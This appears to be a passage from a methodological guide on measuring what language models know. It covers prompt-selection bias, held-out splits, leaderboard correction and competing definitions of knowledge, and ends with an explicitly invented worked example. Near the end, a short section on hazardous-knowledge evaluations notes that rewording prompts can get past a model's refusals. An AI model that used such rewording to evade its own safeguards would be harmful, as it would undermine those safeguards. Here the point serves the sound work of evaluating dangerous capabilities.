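Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, recommend dividing the labelled data into three parts: 10–20% for writing and revising prompts, 40–60% for comparing a fixed list of candidates, and 20–30% for scoring the best one. Researchers must not revise the prompts after seeing the comparison. Fang and colleagues add that nested cross-validation, a common remedy in machine learning, is less useful here because it retrains a model on different parts of the data, whereas a fixed model with a fixed prompt normally gives the same answers however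 one divides the questions.

Holding out questions leaves fewer for choosing a prompt and fewer for scoring it. If the evaluator in the first example uses 50 questions to choose and 50 to score, the standard error of the reported score rises from 4.9 to 6.9 points. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions of their 16-question loops on 64 unused questions. This removed the average bias in the reported gain and reduced its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still as large as a typical gain. They estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

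### SIREN's repeated splits

SIREN, a method from Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, uses a limited set of questions more efficiently by splitting it many times. It works as follows:

1. Finish the search for prompts and fix a shortlist.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search did not use, and split it at random into a scoring half and a held-out half.
3. Compute each prompt's accuracy s on the scoring half, and give it a weight proportional to exp(s/τ), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. A small τ gives the top prompt nearly all the weight, and a large τ spreads it out.
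4. Compute each prompt's accuracy on the held-out half, and average these accuracies using the weights.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with new splits (ten in the main experiments) and average the results.
6. Estimate the uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions 2,000 times. The calculation includes each question's effect on the prompts' weights as well as on the held-out scores.

With a single split, the result depends heavily on which questions land in which half. Repeating the split lets nearly every question be used for choosing a prompt in some splits and for scoring in others. Zhang and colleagues also tested simpler versions that always keep the top prompt. These versions' estimates differed from targets computed from the whole pool by an average of 1.28 points with one split and 0.56 with ten. The benefit levels off quickly. In a simulation with 500 questions, going from one split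 to five narrowed SIREN's confidence interval by 22%, and going from five to ten narrowed it by only another 4%.

SIREN weights the prompts rather than keeping only the best-scoring one because, when prompts nearly tie, the winner changes from split to split, and the calculated interval doesn't account for those changes. In simulations with two prompts, keeping only the winner gave intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time but contained it as little as 89.8% of the time. With weights, the intervals contained it at least 93.7% of the time.

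In another simulation, similar to the example of 20 equally good prompts, every prompt had a true accuracy of 59.6% and was tested on the same 500 questions. The best score was too high by 1.5 points with 3 prompts, 3.1 with 10 and 4.0 with 50, while SIREN's average error stayed within 0.4 points. If the scores had been independent, the best of 50 would have been about 4.9 points too high. A system with 50 prompts got a higher best score than an equally good system with 3 prompts 94% of the time. Comparing two models by their best scores is therefore unfair if one was tested with more prompts.

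The results on real questions are harder to interpret. On maths and law questions from MMLU-Pro, the best score exceeded Zhang and colleagues' reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN stayed within 0.2 points of it. These experiments set τ to 1, and because accuracy only runs from 0 to 1, prompts get similar weights. A prompt that scores 70% gets 1.1 times the weight of one that scores 60%. The reference value uses the same weights, so it is close to a plain average over the shortlist. Much of the gap between it and the best score may therefore be a real difference between the best prompt and a typical one.

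In one case, the reference for Qwen2.5-7B was 21.3% and the best prompt scored 32.4%. Choosing the top prompt on half of the questions and scoring it on the other half gave 32.3%, averaged over ten splits, so almost none of the 11-point gap was luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison mixes estimation error with differences between reporting rules. An evaluator who plans to use only the top prompt should choose a much smaller τ or use repeated splits, keeping the top prompt each time.

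### Correcting a leaderboard

Public leaderboards have the same problem when they pick the top model and report its score on the same questions. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much this inflates the top model's score, without holding out any questions. Their method, RULER, randomly draws m tasks from the benchmark's N, allowing repeats, and ranks the models on that sample. It then subtracts the winner's score on the full benchmark from its score on the sample. The correction is the average of this difference over thousands of samples, multiplied by √(m/N).

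The samples must be smaller than the benchmark (about 270 tasks for a benchmark of 500). With full-sized samples, small gaps between the leading models would count too much as real differences. Smaller samples are noisier, so the noise outweighs those gaps, and the factor √(m/N) then scales the result back to the full benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified tests models on 500 programming tasks. In a February 2026 snapshot with 173 entries, two were tied for first place at 79.2%, and RULER lowered both to 78.3%. This correction of 0.9 points is small, but people declare new leaders over similarly small differences. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those rises were smaller than the correction.

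Across 14 benchmarks, the correction to the winning model's score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and was largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. To check the method, Xu and colleagues ranked models on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescored them on the other half. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points.

An evaluator could apply the same calculation to a table of results for different prompts. It would suit a fixed list of paraphrases better than Hu and Tang's loops, where each new prompt depends on how earlier ones scored. Xu and colleagues warn that adaptive submissions can add bias beyond what their method corrects.

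### Prompt inflation and deflation

A score can also be unrepresentative because the prompt is unusually good or bad for that model. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (*One prompt is not enough*, 2026) studied this in embedding models, which convert texts into lists of numbers so that a program can search or group them by meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. The researchers tested six models on 11 datasets, using about 40 instructions written by language models for each dataset, and compared the results with the models' scores on MTEB, a public benchmark that uses one instruction per task.

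They call it prompt inflation when the published score is high compared with the scores from other reasonable prompts, and prompt deflation when it is low. A Qwen3 model's published score was inflated on a search task, while the BGE models' published scores were deflated on three tasks, including classifying the sentiment of tweets. Most models' published scores were above the median more often than not.

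Prompt choice also affected the ranking. When bge-large used its best prompts and the other models kept their defaults, it rose from fifth place to third. When one model used its best prompts and the others used their worst, any of the six could come first, including bge-small, which was last when all the models used their defaults. Someone writing their own comparison could choose the other models' prompts, which a developer who submits one model can't do.

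A prompt that suits a model unusually well will also score well on new questions, so held-out questions would not remove prompt inflation. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen chose the best prompts on the same data they used for the rankings, so some of the movement in the rankings may be luck, and the study doesn't measure how much. An evaluator needs held-out questions to measure how well the chosen prompt works, and should report the spread of scores over many prompts to describe a model's typical performance.

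### How the error affects each selection rule

For a whole relation, the correct-answer rule picks the prompt with the highest average probability of the correct answer. Luck affects both this average and accuracy. In the example with 20 equally good prompts, if the luck in the two measures has a correlation of 0.8, the chosen prompt's measured accuracy will be about 0.8 × 9.1 = 7.3 points too high. Scoring the prompt on held-out facts removes this excess, but not the credit a tuned prompt gets for answer patterns learned during tuning.

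The top-token rule avoids the error completely when the evaluator applies it to each fact separately, because each choice depends only on the model's probabilities for that fact. The rule can still select a bad wording when the model gives a wrong answer high probability.

When the evaluator chooses one prompt for a whole relation, a little of the error can remain even though the rule never uses the answers. Suppose one wording works well for famous people and another for obscure ones. If the sample happens to contain many famous people, the rule may choose the first wording because the model is more confident with it, and that wording may also score higher than it would on a typical sample. The evaluator can easily avoid this by choosing the prompt on a separate set of subjects, since they don't need the answers for those subjects.

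When the correct-answer rule selects a wording for each fact, testing on held-out facts does not fix the problem. The rule would still use the correct answer to each new fact to choose its wording, so wordings that produce the right answer by chance would still raise the score.

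## Whether knowing means answering once, usually or always

BERT predicted Microsoft as the developer of DirectX with two of the three wordings and Intel with the other. Whether that counts as knowing the fact depends on what an evaluator wants to claim.

| Claim about a fact | Score that fits | Result for DirectX |
|---|---|---|
| The model has stored it somewhere | Any-correct | Yes |
| Someone who asks in an ordinary way will get it | Average over the variants | Two times in three |
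| Someone who tries every variant and keeps the most confident answer will get it | Top-token | No |
| The model gives it however one asks | All-correct | No |

The correct-answer rule, applied to each fact separately, also tests storage, though it can miss facts that the any-correct score counts.

Adding a wording can never lower the any-correct score or raise the all-correct score, so the gap between them tends to widen as the number of wordings grows. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time, independently for each wording, then with ten wordings its any-correct score is almost 100% and its all-correct score is about 35% (0.9^10). Both scores are hard to interpret unless the evaluator also reports the number of wordings.

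### The case for counting one success

Faghih and colleagues, who found that paraphrasing switched many answers between right and wrong, treat the any-correct score as an approximate upper limit on what a model knows. They argue that correct guesses are very rare when a model has to write its own answer. A model that knew only that the capital of France was a city would still have thousands of cities to choose from. One right answer is therefore strong evidence that the model knows the fact.

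Their results for four of the 13 models, without step-by-step reasoning, were:

| Benchmark and model | Average over wordings | Any-correct | All-correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 37.4% | 49.2% | 25.0% |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4o | 17.4% | 31.0% | 7.6% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3 32B | 4.0% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| SimpleQA, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, GPT-4.1 | 73.7% | 85.7% | 58.5% |
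| TruthfulQA, GPT-4o | 55.8% | 72.2% | 40.2% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 32B | 61.3% | 75.5% | 44.1% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen3 0.6B | 21.3% | 43.1% | 8.5% |

The SimpleQA results fit the argument. The smallest model's 0.3% is weak evidence on its own, because the model declined to answer 96% of the paraphrases and so rarely guessed. But when it reasoned first, it attempted more than half of them, and its any-correct score was still only 1.2%. Most of the 12-point gap between GPT-4.1's average and its any-correct score therefore probably reflects real knowledge, although a stronger model can also make better guesses.

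On TruthfulQA, the same tiny model doubled its score when given several tries. It may well have stored some of the answers, since the questions cover more familiar things. But many of the questions are about a superstition or popular belief, and a model can get those right just by denying it. Because there are so few kinds of answer, at least one wording is quite likely to produce the right one.

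The argument fails for relations with a few common answers, such as native languages. There are thousands of languages, but a single wording that always produces "French" would get most of LAMA's native-language questions right. Whether the argument holds depends on how often the model's most common guesses are right, and the number of possible answers is a poor guide to that.

### Declined answers

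The all-correct score has a problem too, because one refusal to answer counts as a failure. GPT-4o declined to answer 64% of the SimpleQA paraphrases, while GPT-4.1 declined only 14%. When they answered, GPT-4o was right slightly more often (48% against 43%). Much of the difference between their all-correct scores, 7.6% and 25.0%, may therefore come from GPT-4o's more frequent refusals. An evaluator who wants to measure knowledge should report refusals separately or require the model to answer.

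Willingness to answer also complicates an experiment in which Faghih and colleagues tried to recover facts that models recall only under some wordings. They had each model paraphrase the question several times before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the share of right answers for six of seven models, including GPT-4.1 (from 39.4% to 41.8%) and GPT-3.5 (from 9.2% to 12.3%). But GPT-3.5's wrong answers rose far more, from 39.5% to 68.2%, because it declined much less often. Of the answers it gave, the share that were right fell from 19% to 15%.

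### Hundreds of prompts per fact

MyriadLAMA, a 2024 dataset by Zhao and colleagues, is an early large-scale example of the any-correct definition. It expands LAMA's templates and includes several names for many subjects, which makes roughly 260 prompts per question. Zhao and colleagues counted a fact as present in a model if at least one prompt produced it.

| Model | Average | Best template per relation | Any-correct |
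|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, trained with whole words masked | 13.6% | 45.0% | 66.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, no solved examples | 34.3% | 71.0% | 87.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, four solved examples | 72.7% | 77.3% | 86.3% |

Solved examples in the same wording as the question more than doubled Llama's average but left its any-correct score almost unchanged. We would expect this if the any-correct score measures what the model has stored, because examples can help a model produce a fact but can't add it to the model's parameters.

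BERT's 66.4% is much harder to believe. Zhao and colleagues also tested the templates with meaningless text in place of the subject. For the relation between a thing and its kind, BERT's probability for "science" averaged 8%, but it was 53% with the template "[Y] contains [X] as one of its elements". That template alone could give BERT credit for nearly every science in the data. With 260 prompts per question, other templates may well have the same effect.

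### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

Another way to define knowledge is to look at all the plausible answers instead of the one the model happens to give. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, give each candidate answer a score and ask how often a right answer beats a wrong one. If C is the set of right answers (there can be several, such as "NYC" and "New York City"), W the set of plausible wrong answers and s the score, then for one wording of the question

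K = (number of pairs with s(c) > s(w)) / (|C| × |W|), where c is in C and w is in W

The degree of knowledge is the average of K over all wordings, and a model knows a fact fully if K is 1 for every wording. Random scores would give a K of about 0.5, so 0.5 means no knowledge rather than half of it.

The score can be the probability that the model writes the answer, or it can come from the model's internal activity. In one example, Gemma 2 9B was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine.

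| Answer | Correct | Probability of writing it | Score from internal activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight right-wrong pairs. When the answers are ranked by probability, "Volvo" ranks above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" ranks above none, so K is 3/8. When they are ranked by internal activity, both right answers rank above all four wrong ones, so K is 1.

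The full study used about 1,700 questions about spouses, authors, record labels and manufacturers, which Gekhman and colleagues chose because they considered the answers hard to guess. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it hadn't come up. The internal score came from a simple classifier trained on other questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, K was 40% higher in relative terms with this classifier than with the best score based on output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama 3 8B.

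For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Even a score that requires only one correct answer can therefore miss facts that a model has stored.

The classifier learned from other facts of the same relations, as tuned prompts do, so its results call for some caution. Manufacturers may be easier to guess than Gekhman and colleagues assumed, since the word-counting program of Zhong and colleagues did well on them. But the gap appeared in all four relations for all three models, and it's hard to see how the classifier could infer who someone married from patterns in names. A bigger limitation is that the study used only one wording per question, to save computation, so the models might have produced some of the "hidden" facts under another wording.

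### Stored facts and recallable facts

Calderon and colleagues count a fact as stored if the model passes at least one of the two tests that supply the Wikipedia passage, and as known if it passes all four ordinary questions. The model passes each one if, of its eight responses, more than half of the gradable ones are right.

Requiring a majority of responses to be correct makes a model much less likely to pass by luck. If each response is an independent guess with a 20% chance of being right, at least one of eight will be right 83% of the time, but five or more will be right only 1% of the time. A model that makes the same lucky guess every time would still pass, so the researchers also tried to exclude facts that a reader could guess from the passage.

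Measuring storage and recall separately shows where models differ. The share of facts not stored was 85% for the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, and 23% for the largest, with 27 billion. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference between popular and obscure facts was mostly in recall, so a storage score alone would miss most of what a user asking about an obscure subject would notice. The model had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most visited Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it could recall only 84.6% of the stored popular facts and 63.3% of the stored obscure ones.

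In models trained to reason, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall directly, and only 5–20% of those it had apparently not stored. This is good evidence that the storage test measures something real, because if its successes were mostly luck, reasoning should have helped about equally in both groups.

The "every" half of the definition covers reversed questions as well as different wordings, so a model has to name both the club where Oasis played its first gig and the band that played its first gig there. GPT-5 recalled 83% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. An evaluator who takes "every" to mean only every wording should leave out the reversed questions.

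### Five states of knowledge

Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *KScope*, classify the whole distribution of a model's answers instead of counting right ones. They wrote 20 paraphrases of each question, collected 100 responses, and ran a series of statistical tests:

1. If significantly more than half of the responses are refusals or fall outside the listed options, knowledge is absent.
2. If the remaining responses could plausibly be random guesses spread evenly over the options, knowledge is also absent.
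3. Otherwise, drop the options that are clearly less frequent until two are left.
4. If one of the two is significantly more frequent than the other, the model is consistent, and either correct or wrong. If neither is, the model is conflicted. Its state is "conflicting correct" if the right answer is one of the two and "conflicting wrong" if it isn't.

The tests can distinguish cases that a single measure of uncertainty, such as entropy, cannot. A model whose answers have shares of 45%, 45% and 10% has almost the same entropy (1.37 bits) as one with shares of 60%, 20% and 20%, but only the second has a single most common answer.

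A model that gives the right answer in 60 of 100 responses and splits the rest evenly is classed as "consistent correct", although an ordinary user would get a wrong answer 40% of the time. The category therefore corresponds to *usually* answering correctly, and nearly every such fact would fail under the all-correct score.

Xiao and colleagues applied the method to nine models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, using two medical datasets and two general ones, all with three options per question. The models were consistent more often than conflicted, and when they were conflicted, the right answer was usually among their top answers. An any-correct score would count those facts as known and an all-correct score would not, so the label "conflicting correct" describes them better than either score.

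### Which error costs more

Suppose an evaluator thinks that a model has stored 20% of a set of facts. With ten wordings, a stored fact produces at least one right answer 95% of the time, and a fact that isn't stored does so 10% of the time by luck. After one success, the probability that the model has stored the fact is

0.2 × 0.95 / (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.10) = 70%

With no successes, the probability that the model knows the fact falls to about 1%. Whether the 70% after one success is enough depends on which error is worse. If missing a stored fact is nine times as bad as crediting the model with one it lacks, the evaluator should count any fact with a probability above 10%, so one success is enough. If the ratio is reversed, the threshold rises to 90% and one success is no longer enough.

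In a test for hazardous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, one correct answer is usually enough to count as knowing. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* prioritises avoiding underestimates, because skilled or malicious users may bring out abilities that a simple question doesn't. It cites research in which better elicitation improved performance as much as five to twenty times more training computation would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security (2025)* recommends putting in as much effort as a motivated bad actor would, but concedes that there is no clear stopping point. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations (2025)* recommends treating the results as lower bounds and leaving a safety margin.

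The any-correct score suits this purpose, but it can exaggerate what an attacker would get, because an attacker has no answer key. In Gekhman and colleagues' study, at least one of the 1,000 sampled answers was right for 44% of the questions, but the most probable one was right for only 22%. How close an attacker could get to the higher figure depends on whether they can recognise or test a right answer. The AI Security Institute distinguishes attackers partly by their expertise in judging a model's output. A sensible evaluation of hazardous knowledge would report both scores.

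Knowledge is also only part of the risk, because a model may know hazardous facts and still refuse to state them. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, measures knowledge and refusals separately for this reason. The two are easy to confuse in a search over wordings, since a rewording may succeed by retrieving the fact or by getting past a refusal.

In a test of reliability, by contrast, such as whether a model is safe to use for drug doses without a reference book, the dangerous error is counting a lucky answer as knowledge, so the all-correct score or a high threshold on the average is the better choice. Even one failure in ten wordings matters, because someone who asks only once may use the wording that fails.

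NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI bodies, warns that elicitation can over-fit or miss abilities that a model doesn't show under default settings. It says an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a model's ability may keep adjusting the prompts, for example to reduce refusals, but should document every change and its effect on the results. An evaluator interested in typical performance should test the model under the conditions in which people will use it.

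### A worked report

A model can satisfy all of these definitions through an answer prior alone. If it outputs "French" for every person, whatever the wording, it counts as knowing which language French speakers speak, whether knowing means answering correctly once, usually or always. An evaluator therefore needs to run the same prompts with the subject removed and score the results the same way.

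The following data are invented. An evaluator asks about the native languages of six people with three wordings:

- A: "The native language of [X] is ___"
- B: "[X] grew up speaking ___"
- C: "The mother tongue of [X] is ___"

Each cell gives the most probable answer and its probability. Where that answer is wrong, the probability of the right one follows in brackets.

| Person (right answer) | A | B | C |
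|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (French) | French 0.90 | French 0.80 | French 0.85 |
| 2 (French) | French 0.60 | English 0.50 (0.30) | French 0.40 |
| 3 (English) | French 0.60 (0.20) | English 0.55 | French 0.45 (0.35) |
| 4 (Welsh) | Welsh 0.70 | Welsh 0.60 | Welsh 0.75 |
| 5 (Finnish) | French 0.50 (0.42) | Finnish 0.40 | Finnish 0.35 |
| 6 (Thai) | French 0.60 (0.02) | English 0.50 (0.05) | French 0.40 (0.03) |
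| Subject removed | French 0.60 | English 0.50 | French 0.40 |

For the control, the evaluator scores the answers in the last row as if the model had given them for all six people.

| Score | With the names | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Any-correct | 5 of 6 (83%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Correct-answer rule, per fact | 4 of 6 (67%) | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Average over wordings | 11 of 18 (61%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
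| Top-token rule, per fact | 3 of 6 (50%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| All-correct | 2 of 6 (33%) | 0 of 6 (0%) |

The same model "knows" from a third to five sixths of the facts, depending on the definition. These scores did not require choosing a prompt for the whole relation, so they don't need held-out facts. However, six facts are far too few for a real test.

Comparing the rows is more informative than subtracting the second column from the first, which would be a mistake here, as it was with the random-weight control. For person 2, the answers and their probabilities are the same as with no name at all, so two right answers out of three are no evidence of knowledge. Person 3's only right answer comes from wording B, which favours English anyway. For person 1, however, the name changes B's answer from "English" to "French" and raises A's probability from 0.60 to 0.90.

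Person 4 is the clearest success, since all three wordings produce the correct answer with the name and none produces it without the name. Person 5 is the most awkward case, because two wordings produce "Finnish", which is evidence that the model associates this person with it, but both selection rules keep wording A, which produces "French". The top-token rule keeps wording A because "French" has a higher probability there than the top answer under either of the other wordings. The correct-answer rule keeps it because "Finnish" is also more probable there than under the other two, though still less probable than "French".

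The evaluator could then report that there is evidence of storage for three of the six facts (persons 1, 4 and 5), that an ordinary question has a 61% chance of getting the right answer, and that the model gives two of the facts under all three wordings. The claim about storage needs one more check, because if person 5 has a Finnish-sounding name, the model may be guessing from that. Removing the name can't rule this out, since it removes the clue too. Asking about invented people with similar names, as Saynova and colleagues did, would show whether the name alone is enough to produce "Finnish".
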